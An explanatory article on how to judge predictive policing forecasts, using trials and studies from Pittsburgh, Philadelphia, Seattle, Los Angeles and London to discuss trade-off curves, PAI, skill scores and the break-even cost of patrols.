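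*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares predictive models with traditional hot-spot policing in a 300-day simulation of Baltimore. The predictive approach was more accurate in the short term, but it amplified bias in the distribution of patrols faster. Simulated officers detect crimes where they patrol, and those detections are added to the data used for the next forecasts. Accuracy therefore depends partly on the patrols, so the result is hard to compare with curves drawn from a fixed set of past crimes.

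### When past crime is too sparse

Complex models are more likely to help where each cell has few or no recorded crimes. In the Aargau data of Kadar and colleagues, a cell had one burglary every four and a half years on average. A 12-month count would be zero in most cells, so it could not rank them. Information about buildings, residents and nearby places can distinguish some of these cells, and Kadar and colleagues report that basic models without it did worse.

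Models are also hard to train when crime is rare. A model that always predicted "no burglary" in Aargau would be right 99.94% of the time. To get around this, the team kept every burglary in the training data and randomly drew an equal number of burglary-free cases. They trained a model on this balanced sample, repeated the process with new random draws, and averaged the forecasts. Each model was trained on only a small part of the burglary-free data, but together the models covered much more of it.

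The team's large gain at 5% of the area was over a standard random forest, so it measures the benefit of this training method, not the lead over a map of past burglaries. Still, the Portland contest provides similar evidence, since Flaxman and colleagues' model had its largest lead over a density map when crimes were rare.

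## Pittsburgh: using the curve to set a patrol budget

The Pittsburgh curves helped the researchers choose forecasting models, but the police also had to decide how many cells to patrol, and so what share of the city to cover. That decision requires information the curves do not contain, starting with how much time officers have.

### From officer hours to an area share

The Pittsburgh Bureau of Police wanted officers to spend an average of 15 minutes per shift in each flagged cell. With three shifts, that made 45 minutes a day. Officers were to fit these patrols into the time left over from emergency calls and other duties. The conversion from time to area is simple:

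area share = (patrol hours per day ÷ hours per cell per day) ÷ number of cells in the city

The programme had 36 cells, about 0.5% of the city, which required 27 hours of patrol a day at 45 minutes per cell. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that officers delivered an average of 35.5 minutes per cell per day, or about 21 hours. At 45 minutes per cell, those 21 hours would have covered only 28 cells, or 0.4% of the city. At 15 minutes, they would have covered 85 cells, or about 1.2%. Two departments that flag the same share of the city can therefore patrol their flagged cells for very different amounts of time, and the curve does not measure that difference.

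### A year of alternating patrols

The field trial ran from 6 November 2017 to 4 November 2018. The researchers split each of the city's six police zones into two halves with similar areas and similar amounts of past violent crime. In the first week, one randomly chosen half of each zone received extra patrols, and the halves then swapped every week. In this crossover design, which is borrowed from medicine, each half serves in turn as the comparison for the other. The design assumes that a patrol's effect does not last into the following week. Earlier research cited by the team found that the deterrent effect usually fades within an hour or two after officers leave.

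Every week, in each half-zone, the 12-month moving average picked three chronic hot spots and the neural network trained on rises in crime picked three temporary ones. Police saw only the picks in the half due for patrols, and the researchers kept the others as controls. Control hot spots still had normal policing, including an average of 1.9 proactive patrols a week, compared with 12.9 in the treated hot spots.

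The table gives the number of serious violent crimes over the year. The last column uses the published standard deviations.

| Hot spots | Cell-weeks per group | Crimes, control | Crimes, treated | Change | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic | 936 | 80 | 61 | −24% | 1.6 |
| Temporary | 936 | 15 | 10 | −33% | 1.0 |
| All | 1,872 | 95 | 71 | −25% | 1.9 |

Crime fell by a larger percentage in the temporary hot spots, but the drop amounts to five crimes, and a difference that size could easily be chance. For the same patrol time, the number of crimes fell nearly four times as much in the chronic hot spots. However, the temporary hot spots covered 9.0% of the city over the year, compared with 1.8% for the chronic ones.

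The control hot spots show how well the forecasts worked, since extra patrols did not lower their crime counts. They captured 95 of Pittsburgh's 1,461 serious violent crimes that year, or 6.5% of the total on 0.5% of the city's area, for a PAI of about 13. The patrols apparently prevented 24 crimes, only 1.6% of the city's total. Most of the crime that a forecast captures will still happen after patrols begin.

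Crime did not seem to move to neighboring cells. Cells next to treated hot spots had 149 serious violent crimes, and those next to control hot spots had 163.

### Why the published interval is too narrow

The difference is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and its 95% interval runs from about 49 fewer crimes to one more. The paper's regression has the same central estimate of 24 fewer crimes over the year, but a much narrower interval of roughly 17 to 32 fewer. Per cell-week, that is 0.0128 fewer crimes, with an interval of 0.009 to 0.017.

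The published interval is too narrow because the regression pools the hot spots with the rest of the city. It covers 361,719 cell-weeks, nearly all from quiet cells where the number of violent crimes is almost always zero. The team used ordinary least squares, which normally assumes that random variation is equally large everywhere. The variance is about 0.004 across the whole data set but about ten times larger in the hot spots. Using the citywide figure for the hot spots gives a standard error of 0.0021 instead of 0.0069 and almost exactly reproduces the published interval.

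Pooling can justify a narrower interval if it helps explain why some cell-weeks have more crime than others. Here the model explains less than 1% of the variation, so the wider interval is more trustworthy.

The trial is therefore suggestive evidence that the patrols worked. Research on similar programmes makes the result more believable. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, classes hot-spot policing in general as effective at reducing overall crime. The size of the effect in Pittsburgh is still very uncertain.

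The paper also reports that foot patrols, but not car patrols, reduced violent crime. This finding is weaker, because officers chose whether to walk or drive, and its standard errors come from the same kind of regression.

### When the next cell is worth patrolling

Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimate that the programme avoided $3,411,328 in costs to victims and society, for $286,906 worth of patrols. That is a return of nearly 12 to 1 for the 36 cells together. A department that wants to know whether to add a 37th cell needs to consider that cell alone. It is worth patrolling if

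expected crimes × share prevented × cost per crime > cost of the patrols

The paper does not make this calculation, but its figures are enough for a rough version. The programme used 7,744 officer-hours at $37.05 an hour, including benefits, which comes to about $153 for each of its 1,872 cell-weeks. Each prevented crime avoids about $142,000 in costs. If patrols prevent 25% of crimes, they save about $35,500 for every crime expected without them. The patrols then break even at 153 ÷ 35,500, or about 0.004 expected crimes per cell-week. This is one serious violent crime per cell every four and a half years, close to the average for all the city's cells.

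| Type of cell | Crimes per cell-week without extra patrols | Value of crimes prevented | Cost of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic hot spot | 0.085 | $3,030 | $153 |
| Temporary hot spot | 0.016 | $570 | $153 |
| Next to a hot spot | 0.014 | $490 | $153 |
| Average cell | 0.004 | $140 | $153 |

The temporary hot spots had only slightly more crime than cells bordering a hot spot. Patrolling them would still be worth the cost at these values, but so would patrolling many places the network did not flag.

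The break-even crime level is close to the average, so the stopping point on the trade-off curve is where the local slope falls to about 1, parallel to the diagonal. PAI is the wrong guide here because it averages over all the cells flagged so far. In the ten-cell city, PAI is still 1.6 with half the area flagged, even though the fifth cell had no crime.

The share of crimes prevented is the least certain number in the calculation. This uncertainty hardly matters for chronic hot spots, where patrols would cover their cost by preventing just 1.3% of crimes. Patrols in temporary hot spots would need to prevent about 7%, which is well within the trial's uncertainty, so the case for them is less certain.

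The cost per crime is also uncertain. The paper's list of costs per crime implies that the 24 fewer crimes were 20 aggravated assaults, three rapes and one robbery, with no difference in homicides. A homicide costs $10.5 million on that list, so one more or one fewer homicide in either group would have changed the estimated benefit by about three times its total. If we instead use the average cost of all serious violent crimes in the city that year, including its 37 homicides, each crime costs about $360,000 and break-even falls to about 0.0017 crimes per cell-week.

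### Officer time and unmeasured harms

If Pittsburgh followed the rule literally, it would patrol every cell with even slightly more crime than average. No department could do this with the officers it has. The planned patrols for 36 cells required about half of the time patrol officers had between other duties. All of that time would cover about 72 cells, or 1% of the city.

Beyond that point, $153 is no longer the real cost of another cell. Officers would have to leave a cell they already patrol, answer fewer emergency calls or work more hours. If they leave a cell, the department has to weigh the crime they would have prevented there against the crime they prevent in the new one. A department with fixed hours should therefore start with the cells where an hour of patrol prevents the most harm and continue until the hours run out. It can use the break-even calculation to decide whether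 to seek more hours, or whether to stop early because the remaining cells have too little crime.

The same comparison applies to longer visits. An extra 15 minutes in a chronic hot spot may prevent more crime than the first 15 minutes somewhere quieter, even if each additional visit has less effect than the last. The trial cannot show at what point the extra time would prevent more crime in the quieter place, because every hot spot had the same patrol target.

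Fitzpatrick and colleagues see some room to add hot spots because their curves are still fairly steep beyond 0.5% of the area. They also warn that adding more would spread officers too thinly if patrol hours stayed the same, and that forecasts of temporary hot spots might be less accurate for lower-ranked cells. The 25% reduction comes from the city's highest-ranked cells, so it may not apply to the next few hundred.

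The rule also leaves out harm to residents. Crime analysts counted only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols in treated hot spots and the half hour after each, so the programme did not depend on frequent arrests. The trial did not establish whether the patrols changed residents' trust in the police or how residents felt about seeing officers more often.

Any such harm should be subtracted from the benefit. In the average temporary hot spot, the estimated benefit exceeds the patrol cost by about $417 a week. If the harm to residents exceeded that amount, the patrols there did more harm than good. The harm could also grow with repeated patrols, which matters most for chronic hot spots, because police would patrol some of them nearly every week without the trial's weekly swaps.

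### Philadelphia: very little crime in three cells

Philadelphia tested much heavier patrol in cells of the same size. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. A program called HunchLab picked three cells in each district for one eight-hour shift a day. Officers in the first group heard about the cells at roll call and went there when they could. The second group had a marked police car, usually with two officers, dedicated to the three cells. The third had a dedicated unmarked car, and the fourth patrolled as usual without seeing the forecasts. The experiment covered property crime for three months in the summer of 2015 and, after a new random assignment, violent crime for three months the following winter.

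A cell 500 feet wide is little more than a city block, and officers had to drive through the surrounding streets to patrol it, so the researchers also counted crimes in the neighbouring cells. In the five control districts, these wider areas still had only 68 property crimes in 450 shifts and 24 violent crimes in 460 shifts, or about one violent crime every 19 shifts.

The experiment recorded too few crimes to support firm conclusions. Property crime was 31% lower in the areas with marked cars than in the control areas, but the 95% interval ran from 73% lower to 78% higher. Violent crime was 24% higher than in the control areas where marked cars patrolled and 56% higher where officers were only told about the cells, but neither difference was statistically significant.

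CrimeSolutions rates the programme "Ineffective" and calls several of these differences statistically significant, which contradicts the paper. "Inconclusive" would be a better description.

Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020), in *Was the pope to blame?*, asked whether a different design would have given a clearer answer. In the three flagged cells, excluding their neighbours, a property crime occurred on 3.3% of control shifts (about 15) and 1.3% of shifts with a marked car (about 6). The experiment had only a 14% chance of detecting a reduction that large by their standard calculation, and about a 25% chance in a simulation based on the daily data.

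Doubling the length of the experiment, which a visit by Pope Francis had ruled out, would barely have improved the chance of detecting an effect. Even expanding Philadelphia to the size of London would have raised that chance to only 32% on the standard calculation. The only single change that raised it above 80% was making the flagged areas 15 times larger. This assumes that crime grows in proportion to area, which Taylor and Ratcliffe acknowledge is optimistic. HunchLab had already picked the highest-risk cells, so any added cells would have less crime. The estimate also assumes that one car would be as effective in a much larger area.

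The experiment also shows how much the value of a patrol depends on the type of crime. The wider areas had 0.15 property crimes per shift without the extra patrols, so if the 31% reduction was real, a marked car prevented one property crime every 21 shifts. With two officers working eight hours per shift, that is about 340 officer-hours. Pittsburgh's patrols used a similar amount of time, about 320 officer-hours, for each violent crime they apparently prevented.

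The benefits differ even though the hours are similar. At Pittsburgh's wages, 340 hours cost about $12,600. On the Pittsburgh price list, a theft costs $4,148, a burglary $7,588 and a vehicle theft $12,649. The marked cars therefore would not have paid for themselves through the property crimes prevented during the shift, unless nearly all of those were vehicle thefts. This comparison leaves out the officers' other work, such as answering calls in the flagged cells, and a possible reduction in property crime over the next eight hours, which was too uncertain to confirm.

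Giving every district three cells made the programme less efficient. Among the control districts, the busiest had 157 property crimes during the experimental shifts and the quietest had 49. Moving patrols from quiet districts to busy ones would probably have prevented more crime. Allocating patrols by PAI would have favoured the quietest control district, which had the highest average PAI, 25, even though its wider patrol area had only eight property crimes in three months.

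### Cut-offs that maximise an index

Some researchers set the cut-off at the area share where an accuracy index is highest. The usual indices do not include the number of officers, the cost of patrol or the share of crime that patrols prevent, so their maximum does not show how much ground a department should cover.

*A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* plots PAI against area share for burglaries in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. It averages eight weekly forecasts for each of three mapping methods. All three had their highest PAI at around 2% of the area. In the first week, the best method captured 14 of 84 burglaries at that cut-off, for a PAI of 8.3.

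PAI peaks where the next cell has the same crime density as the cells already flagged. If police stopped there, they would leave out places with nearly as much crime as those they patrolled. In Baton Rouge, the next cells after the 2% cut-off would have had around eight times the city's average burglary density, so a department with enough officers should consider patrolling such cells.

With a perfect ranking, PAI would be highest at the first cell, which is why the Portland contest rewarded small areas. The peak at 2% means that the cells at the top of the list had less crime than those just below them, either by chance or because the methods ranked them badly. The peak is useful for judging a forecast, but it has nothing to do with how many officers the city has.

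The penalised PAI makes larger areas look better than ordinary PAI does, by an amount that depends on the power α applied to the area share. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* suggests two ways to choose α and illustrates them with an imaginary city of 15 hot spots. Adding the hot spots in order shows how much the choice matters:

| Choice of α | Area share with the highest score | Capture share there |
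|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (ordinary PAI) | 1% | 10% |
| α = 0.9 | 2% | 19% |
| α = the capture share itself | 19% | 65% |

The city and its police are the same in every row. The paper gets an α of 0.9 by assuming that police can patrol 2% of the area, then finding the α that makes the index peak there. The index therefore only reproduces the budget that was assumed. A department that already knows it can patrol 2% could skip this step and choose the forecast that captures the most crime at 2%.

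The same paper's second proposal, expected utility, is closer to the marginal rule. It assigns a value to each outcome and ranks models by their average value. In the paper's illustration, a correct prediction is worth +1, whether or not the cell was flagged, a false alarm is worth −0.5 and a missed crime is worth −1. With those values, a cell is worth flagging only if its chance of crime is above 43%. Even Pittsburgh's chronic hot spots had a chance of less than 9% in a given week, so the city would not patrol any cells. If the values instead reflected patrol costs, crime costs and the share of crimes prevented, the method would give the same answer as the marginal rule.

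Wang, Zhang and Yao (2026), in *Optimal prediction threshold and spatial characteristics of burglary crime across cities*, looked for the best cut-off in eight cities in China, the United States and Canada. They trained the same type of neural network on each city's burglaries and made daily forecasts for cells one kilometre wide. Their index, which they call PEI, is different from PEI*. It is the F1 score divided by a factor for cell size:

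PEI = 2n ÷ (m + N) ÷ k

Here n is the number of flagged cells with a burglary, m is the number of flagged cells, and N is the number of cells with a burglary in the whole city. The factor k was 4 in every city, so it did not affect the choice of cut-off.

The researchers measured each cut-off as a multiple of the average number of cells with a burglary per day over the previous week. The best multiple ranged from 1.3 in Montréal to 5 in Minneapolis. The paper does not convert these multiples into areas, but its hit rates and PAI values make it possible to estimate them:

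| City | Best multiple | Flagged area | Share of study area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | 5.0 | 49 km² | 25% |
| Chicago | 2.7 | 100 km² | 6.6% |
| San Francisco | 1.6 | 26 km² | 1.0% |
| Wuhan | 2.3 | 63 km² | 0.3% |

The area shares are not comparable across cities because each study area is a rectangle drawn around the city. San Francisco's rectangle is mostly ocean, and flagging 5% of it captured 99.98% of burglaries. The flagged areas are more informative in square kilometres. All of them are far too large for patrols like Pittsburgh's, which covered about 0.8 km² at a time.

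Wang and colleagues prefer their index partly because, in seven of the eight cities, it changed less than PAI, precision or hit rate across three cut-offs. But an index that hardly changes with the cut-off gives little reason to choose one cut-off over another. They also selected the best multiples on the same test data they used to score them, so the exact values may not hold in later months.

Flagging one more cell raises the F1 score if the chance of a burglary there is greater than half the current score. At the best cut-offs, that threshold is a daily chance of roughly 10% in Chicago and 19% in San Francisco. The threshold is higher in San Francisco because the forecast there scored higher, and this would be true even if patrols cost the same and prevented just as much crime in both cities.

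The threshold is very different with Pittsburgh's figures. Patrolling a whole square kilometre as intensively as the Pittsburgh hot spots would cost about $940 a day. If this prevented 25% of burglaries, each costing $7,588, it would pay for itself only in a cell with at least about 0.5 burglaries a day. The threshold would be lower if the patrols also prevented other crimes, and higher if they prevented fewer burglaries. The cut-off with the highest F1 score would be the same in both cases, and would stay the same even if patrols cost ten times as much.

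## Seattle: high curves from stable crime concentration

Simple counts of past crime did well in Pittsburgh and Dallas because the same places tend to have the most crime year after year. The most detailed evidence comes from Seattle. Weisburd, Groff and Yang (2011), in *Understanding Developmental Crime Trajectories at Places*, matched 1,697,212 police crime reports from 1989 to 2004 to the city's 24,023 street segments. Half of each year's crime occurred on about 5% to 6% of the segments, even though the city had about 28,500 fewer crimes in 2004 than in 1989.

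*The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place* (Weisburd, 2015) compares Seattle with seven other cities and proposes a "law of crime concentration". Under this law, for a given measure of crime and a given small unit of place, the share of places that accounts for a given share of crime always falls within a narrow range. In the five larger cities, half of the crime occurred on 4.2% (Sacramento) to 6.0% (Cincinnati) of street segments. In the three small cities, the range was 2.1% to 3.5%.

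The eight cities were a convenience sample, and Weisburd left out crimes at intersections, which made up a third of the total in one city. The range is narrow in percentage points but wider in relative terms, since crime on the busiest segments was about 24 times as dense as average in the most concentrated cities and 8 times in the least concentrated. Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar point out in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration* that chance alone can produce concentration where crimes are few, but Seattle had more than four crimes per segment per year.

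### The same segments every year

The yearly figures rank segments by the crimes of that same year, so they are points on a hindsight curve. They would look the same in a city where the busiest segments changed completely every January, and there a map of last year's crime would be useless for forecasting. To check for this, Weisburd and colleagues followed each segment over time and used a statistical method to group segments with similar 16-year histories. They found 22 groups, which they combined into broader patterns:

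| Pattern | Share of segments | Crimes per segment per year |
|---|---|---|
| Crime-free | Almost half | Few or none |
| Low and stable | About 30% | Mostly under 5, up to 11 |
| Moderate and stable | 1.2% | About 20 |
| Chronic | 1.0% | More than 80 |
| Rising or falling | About 20% | Varied |

More than 80% of the segments had stable crime levels. The 247 chronic segments had 22% of all crime over the 16 years. Their crime fell by about 14%, but they remained by far the places with the most crime in the city. An earlier study of 14 years of Seattle data, *Trajectories of crime at places* (2004), also found that crime levels were mostly stable. A fairly small group of segments with steep rises or falls accounted for most of the change in the citywide total.

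Crime concentration can be less stable in other places and for other crimes. *Spatial de-concentration of fatal and nonfatal firearm violence in Boston, MA, 2007–2021* found that 62% of shootings in 2007 occurred on a street segment or intersection that had at least one other shooting during the study period. By 2021, this share had fallen to 55%.

Yearly totals also hide short flare-ups. A segment could have twice its usual crime in March and none in April without changing its yearly count. The Seattle study shows that a map of past crime will stay accurate for years, but not how much risk varies from week to week.

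### Why the diagonal is a weak standard

Seattle's chronic segments had about 21 times as much crime per segment as the city overall. A forecast that listed the same 247 segments every week would have a curve far above the diagonal without predicting any change. The researchers identified these segments using all 16 years of data, which slightly overstates how accurate such a forecast would have been, but a segment with more than 80 crimes a year would be near the top of any yearly count.

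The diagonal therefore tests only whether a forecast separates busy places from quiet ones, and a year of crime records is enough for that. An invented city of 1,000 equal cells shows how little height may be left for real forecasting skill to add. In a given week, the city has

- 50 chronic cells with an expected 0.4 crimes each, or 20 in total;
- 945 quiet cells with an expected 0.01 crimes each, or 9.45 in total;
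- 5 normally quiet cells that have flared up to an expected 0.4 crimes each, or 2 in total.

The flare-ups occur in different cells over time, while the set of chronic cells never changes. The expected number of crimes across the city is 31.45 a week, and police can patrol 55 cells, or 5.5% of the area.

A fixed map of past crime flags the 50 chronic cells. It contains no information about flare-ups, so the other five flags go to random cells among the remaining 950. On average, the map captures 63.8% of crime, for a PAI of 11.6. A model that predicts every flare-up flags the 50 chronic cells and the five that flare up, and captures 22 of the 31.45 expected crimes, or 70.0%.

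The fixed map, which requires only old records, raises the curve 58 percentage points above random flagging. Predicting flare-ups is the hard part of forecasting, but it adds only about 6 points more. The map therefore accounts for 90% of the best model's lead over random flagging.

### The known-risk curve and a skill score

No forecaster could expect to capture more than 70.0% of crime with 55 cells. The rest is scattered thinly over 945 quiet cells, and chance determines which of them will have a crime in a given week. The known-risk curve is the expected curve of a forecaster who knows every cell's true crime rate but not these chance outcomes.

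The hindsight curve is much higher. If crimes occur independently, only about 28 cells will have a crime in a typical week, so the hindsight curve reaches 100% with less than 3% of the area flagged. Even a forecaster who knew every cell's crime rate would have a PEI* of only 0.70 at 5.5% of the area, so the hindsight curve greatly overstates how much forecasts could improve.

A better measure of skill is how far a model gets from the fixed map towards the known-risk curve:

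skill score = (model − fixed map) ÷ (known-risk − fixed map)

All terms are capture shares for the same area share, city and period. Meteorologists use scores of the same form to compare weather forecasts with the long-run average for the season. The table gives the results for the invented city with 5.5% of the area flagged.

| Forecast | Crimes captured per week | Capture share | PAI | Skill score |
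|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed map | 20.1 | 63.8% | 11.6 | 0 |
| Model that foresees half of the flare-ups | 21.0 | 66.9% | 12.2 | 0.5 |
| Known-risk forecast | 22.0 | 70.0% | 12.7 | 1 |

The middle model has half the possible skill in this city, yet its PAI is only 5% higher than the map's. A reader who saw its PAI of 12.2 without the map's 11.6 would probably greatly overestimate the model's improvement over the map. A model that does worse than the map has a negative score. In Pittsburgh, the nine models that did worse than the moving average would all have had negative scores over the first 3% of the area.

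The score also depends on how much of the city police can patrol. With 50 cells or fewer, the fixed map and the known-risk forecast capture the same expected share of crime, because a cell with a flare-up is no riskier than a chronic hot spot. The gap opens between 5.0% and 5.5% of the area and then slowly closes. A department that could patrol only 3% of this city would therefore gain nothing by foreseeing the flare-ups. If the flare-ups were more severe than the chronic hot spots, foreseeing them would help at small area shares too.

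In a real city, nobody knows the true crime rates, so researchers can only estimate the known-risk curve. They could fit a model of crime rates and simulate many weeks from it, but the estimate would depend on the model. Using the hindsight curve instead gives a lower bound on the score, but the bound is often very loose. For the model with a true score of 0.5, it is 3.1 ÷ 36.2, or about 0.09.

The numerator is much easier to measure, because it requires only the model, the map and the later crimes. Here the half-skilled model captures about one more crime a week than the map. Researchers should compare the two forecasts over the same large set of weeks, because the share captured in a single week of about 31 crimes has a standard error of more than 8 percentage points.

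### PAI values from different cities and crimes

PAI depends on both a model's skill and how concentrated crime is where the model was tested. Suppose a second city has the same layout, but its chronic and flaring cells have an expected 0.1 crimes a week instead of 0.4. With 5.5% of the area flagged, a fixed map there captures 33.8% of crime, for a PAI of 6.1. A model that predicts every flare-up captures 36.8%, for a PAI of 6.7. Ranked by PAI, this perfect model would fall far below the first city's fixed map, even though the fixed map has no skill.

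Real cities differ just as much. *The Concentration-Dynamics Tradeoff in Crime Hot Spotting* (Mohler, Short and Brantingham, 2017) identifies the smallest set of grid cells that contained a quarter of the crime in Los Angeles and Chicago, and measures how many of those cells were hot spots again in the next period. The PAI values below are 25% divided by the cells' share of city area. They come from choosing cells in hindsight, so they don't depend on a forecasting model.

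| City and crime | Period | Cell width | Area with 25% of crime | Hindsight PAI | Hot spots that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, robbery | 1 week | 200 m | 0.1% | About 250 | 2.9% |
| Los Angeles, robbery | 1 year | 200 m | 0.8% | 31 | 47.2% |
| Los Angeles, robbery | 1 year | 800 m | 2.2% | 11 | 67.6% |
| Los Angeles, assault | 1 year | 200 m | 1.1% | 23 | 28.1% |
| Chicago, robbery | 1 year | 200 m | 2.3% | 11 | 46.5% |

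Yearly robbery hot spots were equally stable in Los Angeles and Chicago, but the hindsight PAI was nearly three times as high in Los Angeles. A forecaster could therefore expect a higher PAI in Los Angeles than in Chicago with the same method. PAI also depends on the type of crime, which helps explain why street crime scored so much higher than burglary in the London test.

The stability found in Seattle is consistent with hot spots that change from week to week. In Los Angeles, only 2.9% of the robbery hot spots were hot spots again the following week. Even a dangerous cell often has no robbery in a given week, so chance largely determines which cells are hot spots. Similarly, in the invented city, only about 20% of the cells with a crime one week have a crime the next, although nearly every cell's risk stays the same.

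Mohler and colleagues accept that chance causes much of the short-term movement, but they argue that police who focus on very small areas should still keep changing them. They note that to capture a quarter of each week's assaults within 0.1% of Los Angeles, police would have to change 99.2% of the locations weekly. That figure applies to hot spots chosen in hindsight, but police have to choose theirs in advance. If chance causes most of the movement, officers who follow last week's list will do worse than those who stay at the chronic hot spots.

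### When a simple map is enough

A police commander might object that forecasting skill doesn't matter if the aim is to place patrols, because every captured crime counts, however easy it was to forecast. Preventing a robbery on a street that has been dangerous for ten years is worth as much as preventing one on a street that nobody expected to be dangerous.

This is right, so the trade-off curve remains the correct graph for choosing patrol areas. In the Pittsburgh trial, chronic hot spots, which are easy to forecast, accounted for most of the apparent reduction in crime. A department with no hot-spot programme would gain far more by patrolling the places on a fixed map than by improving the map.

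A department can use the skill score to decide whether to pay for something better than the map. In the first invented city, a perfect model would put about two more crimes a week inside patrolled areas than the map does. If patrols prevented a quarter of them, as the Pittsburgh estimate suggests, that would be about 25 fewer crimes a year, which the department could weigh against the price of the software. The model's full capture share of 70.0% would be a misleading basis for the purchase, because the department could capture 63.8% without buying anything.

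The objection also assumes that patrols work equally well everywhere and that their distribution doesn't matter. A department could reasonably accept capturing a slightly smaller share of crime to spread patrols more widely, as Fitzpatrick and colleagues did.

### Finding temporary hot spots

Gorr and Lee (2012), in *Longitudinal Study of Crime Hot Spots*, argued that police can easily find chronic hot spots, but that finding temporary ones requires forecasting methods police rarely use. They estimated that their proposed programme would reduce serious violent crime in Pittsburgh by 10% to 20%. The later field trial there apparently prevented only 1.6%, so reaching their estimate would require a much larger or more effective programme.

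In 2015 the two researchers developed the idea into an early warning system, using Pittsburgh's serious violent crimes from 2000 to 2010. They first used kernel density smoothing to map the chronic hot spots, which would receive constant prevention work. Elsewhere in the city, they used simple rules to detect flare-ups, predict whether they would last, and determine when police should arrive and leave. They varied the size of the chronic hot spots and the thresholds of the rules, then compared the resulting programmes on trade-off curves. The curves plotted the share of crimes exposed to prevention against the share of the city where police had prevention work.

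The best programme combined chronic and temporary hot spots. Once police covered the hottest chronic areas, adding temporary hot spots captured more crime than adding an equal area of less severe chronic hot spots. Temporary hot spots were also scattered widely across Pittsburgh, while chronic ones were limited to large commercial areas and the housing next to them.

In the study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, by contrast, adding temporary hot spots to the list lowered the capture share by about 1.5 percentage points. The results may differ because the early warning system sent police to a temporary hot spot only after a flare-up, whereas the field trial needed a fixed number of temporary hot spots every week, even if there were no strong candidates. The 2015 results may also overstate how well the early warning system would work in practice, if they came from the same years that the researchers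 used to tune its thresholds.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because one crime is weak evidence of a flare-up. Suppose flare-ups in the first invented city last several weeks, and a rule flags for patrol any normally quiet cell that had a crime last week. It raises about 11 alarms a week, but only 15% are real flare-ups, because the 945 quiet cells have many isolated crimes. If police can patrol five of the flagged cells, chosen at random, the rule's skill score is about 0.15. If the rule instead requires two crimes in a week, 87% of alarms are real, but it detects only about 6% of the flare-ups each week.

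### Separating skill from concentration

The simplest remedy is to draw a fixed map's curve next to the model's. The map should use at least a year of data where possible, because a map of the last few weeks misses much of the stable pattern and is too easy to beat. The simple maps in the Los Angeles field trial had this weakness.

Another remedy is to forecast deviations from a place's usual crime level, as Fitzpatrick and colleagues did to find temporary hot spots. Learning which cells always have a lot of crime doesn't raise such a model's score. But its ranking leaves out many chronic hot spots, so police shouldn't use it alone to choose patrol areas.

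Researchers can also remove the chronic cells and draw a separate curve for the rest of the city. In the first invented city, this leaves 950 cells and 11.45 expected crimes a week. Flagging five of those cells at random captures 0.5% of the remaining crime, while the model that predicts half of the flare-ups captures 9% and the perfect model captures 17.5%. On the full curve, the same three forecasts capture 63.8%, 66.9% and 70.0% of all crime.

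The separate curve depends on the cutoff researchers use to distinguish chronic cells from other cells. They should set it using only data from before the forecast period, because otherwise they could remove some flare-ups along with the chronic hot spots. The curve also needs a longer test period because it leaves out most of the crime.

In the Pittsburgh trial, temporary hot spots made up half of the control cells but had only 15 of the 95 serious violent crimes in those cells, so most of the forecasts' success came from the moving average that picked chronic hot spots. A combined total would hide the weakness of the temporary hot-spot forecasts.

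## Homicide in London: curves for rare crimes

In Seattle, a map of past crimes predicts future ones well because the busiest streets have dozens of crimes a year. Homicide is too rare for this method. London had 100 knife homicides in the financial year 2017/18, across 4,835 small census areas with about 1,700 residents each. In *Forecasting Knife Homicide Risk from Prior Knife Assaults in 4835 Local Areas*, Massey, Sherman and Coupe (2019) therefore ranked the areas by the previous year's 3,543 non-fatal stabbings, about 70 for every fatal one.

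Police records had no code for stabbing injuries, so the researchers had to read the crime reports to find them. They could place 3,506 assaults and 97 homicides on the map. No area had more than one knife homicide in 2017/18. Their counts give these points on a trade-off curve:

| Areas flagged | Number of areas | Share of areas | Homicides captured | Capture share | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
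| 6 or more assaults | 41 | 0.8% | 6 | 6% | 7.3 |
| 4 or more | 150 | 3.1% | 12 | 12% | 4.0 |
| 2 or more | 790 | 16.3% | 39 | 40% | 2.5 |
| 1 or more | 2,048 | 42.4% | 67 | 69% | 1.6 |

The horizontal axis here shows the share of census areas, not the share of land, because the census areas have similar populations but different sizes. The area under the curve is about 0.67.

In their abstract, Massey and colleagues report a much more impressive result, that 69% of the homicides occurred in just 67 areas, or 1.4% of the total. This figure is calculated in hindsight. Every homicide was in a different area, so any 67 of them would have occurred in 67 areas. To capture the 67 homicides they counted, police would have had to flag all 2,048 areas that had a stabbing the year before.

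The forecast did find real differences in risk. Of the 41 areas with the most stabbings, 15% had a homicide the next year, compared with 1% of areas with no stabbings. Massey and colleagues see no need for a significance test because their data cover every homicide rather than a sample. But police want to know the risk in future years, and chance partly determined which areas had a homicide that year. With homicides in 6 of the 41 areas, the 95% interval for the risk is about 7% to 28%.

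Commanders using the table have to choose between a short list of areas that misses 94% of homicides and a long one that covers two fifths of London. Massey and colleagues suggest doing some prevention work in every area and the most in the riskiest ones. A follow-up paper, *Targeting Knife-Enabled Homicides for Preventive Policing*, uses their figures to work out how police could divide 15-minute patrols among the risk levels.

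### Better than chance, but good enough for patrols?

Wheeler tried a similar forecast with public data on all homicides, not only those with knives. The forecast ranked 4,831 areas by the assaults recorded there from 2008 to 2017, and was tested on 147 homicides from January 2018 to February 2019. The area under a weighted ROC curve, which is almost the same as the area under the trade-off curve for a crime this rare, was 0.66 with a standard error of 0.02, or eight standard errors above chance.

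Ranking the areas by past homicides instead gave a curve close to the diagonal. Most areas have no past homicides, so the ranking can't separate them even if their risks differ. In the decade that Massey and colleagues describe, 590 knife homicides occurred in 523 areas, which leaves almost nine tenths of London's areas tied at zero.

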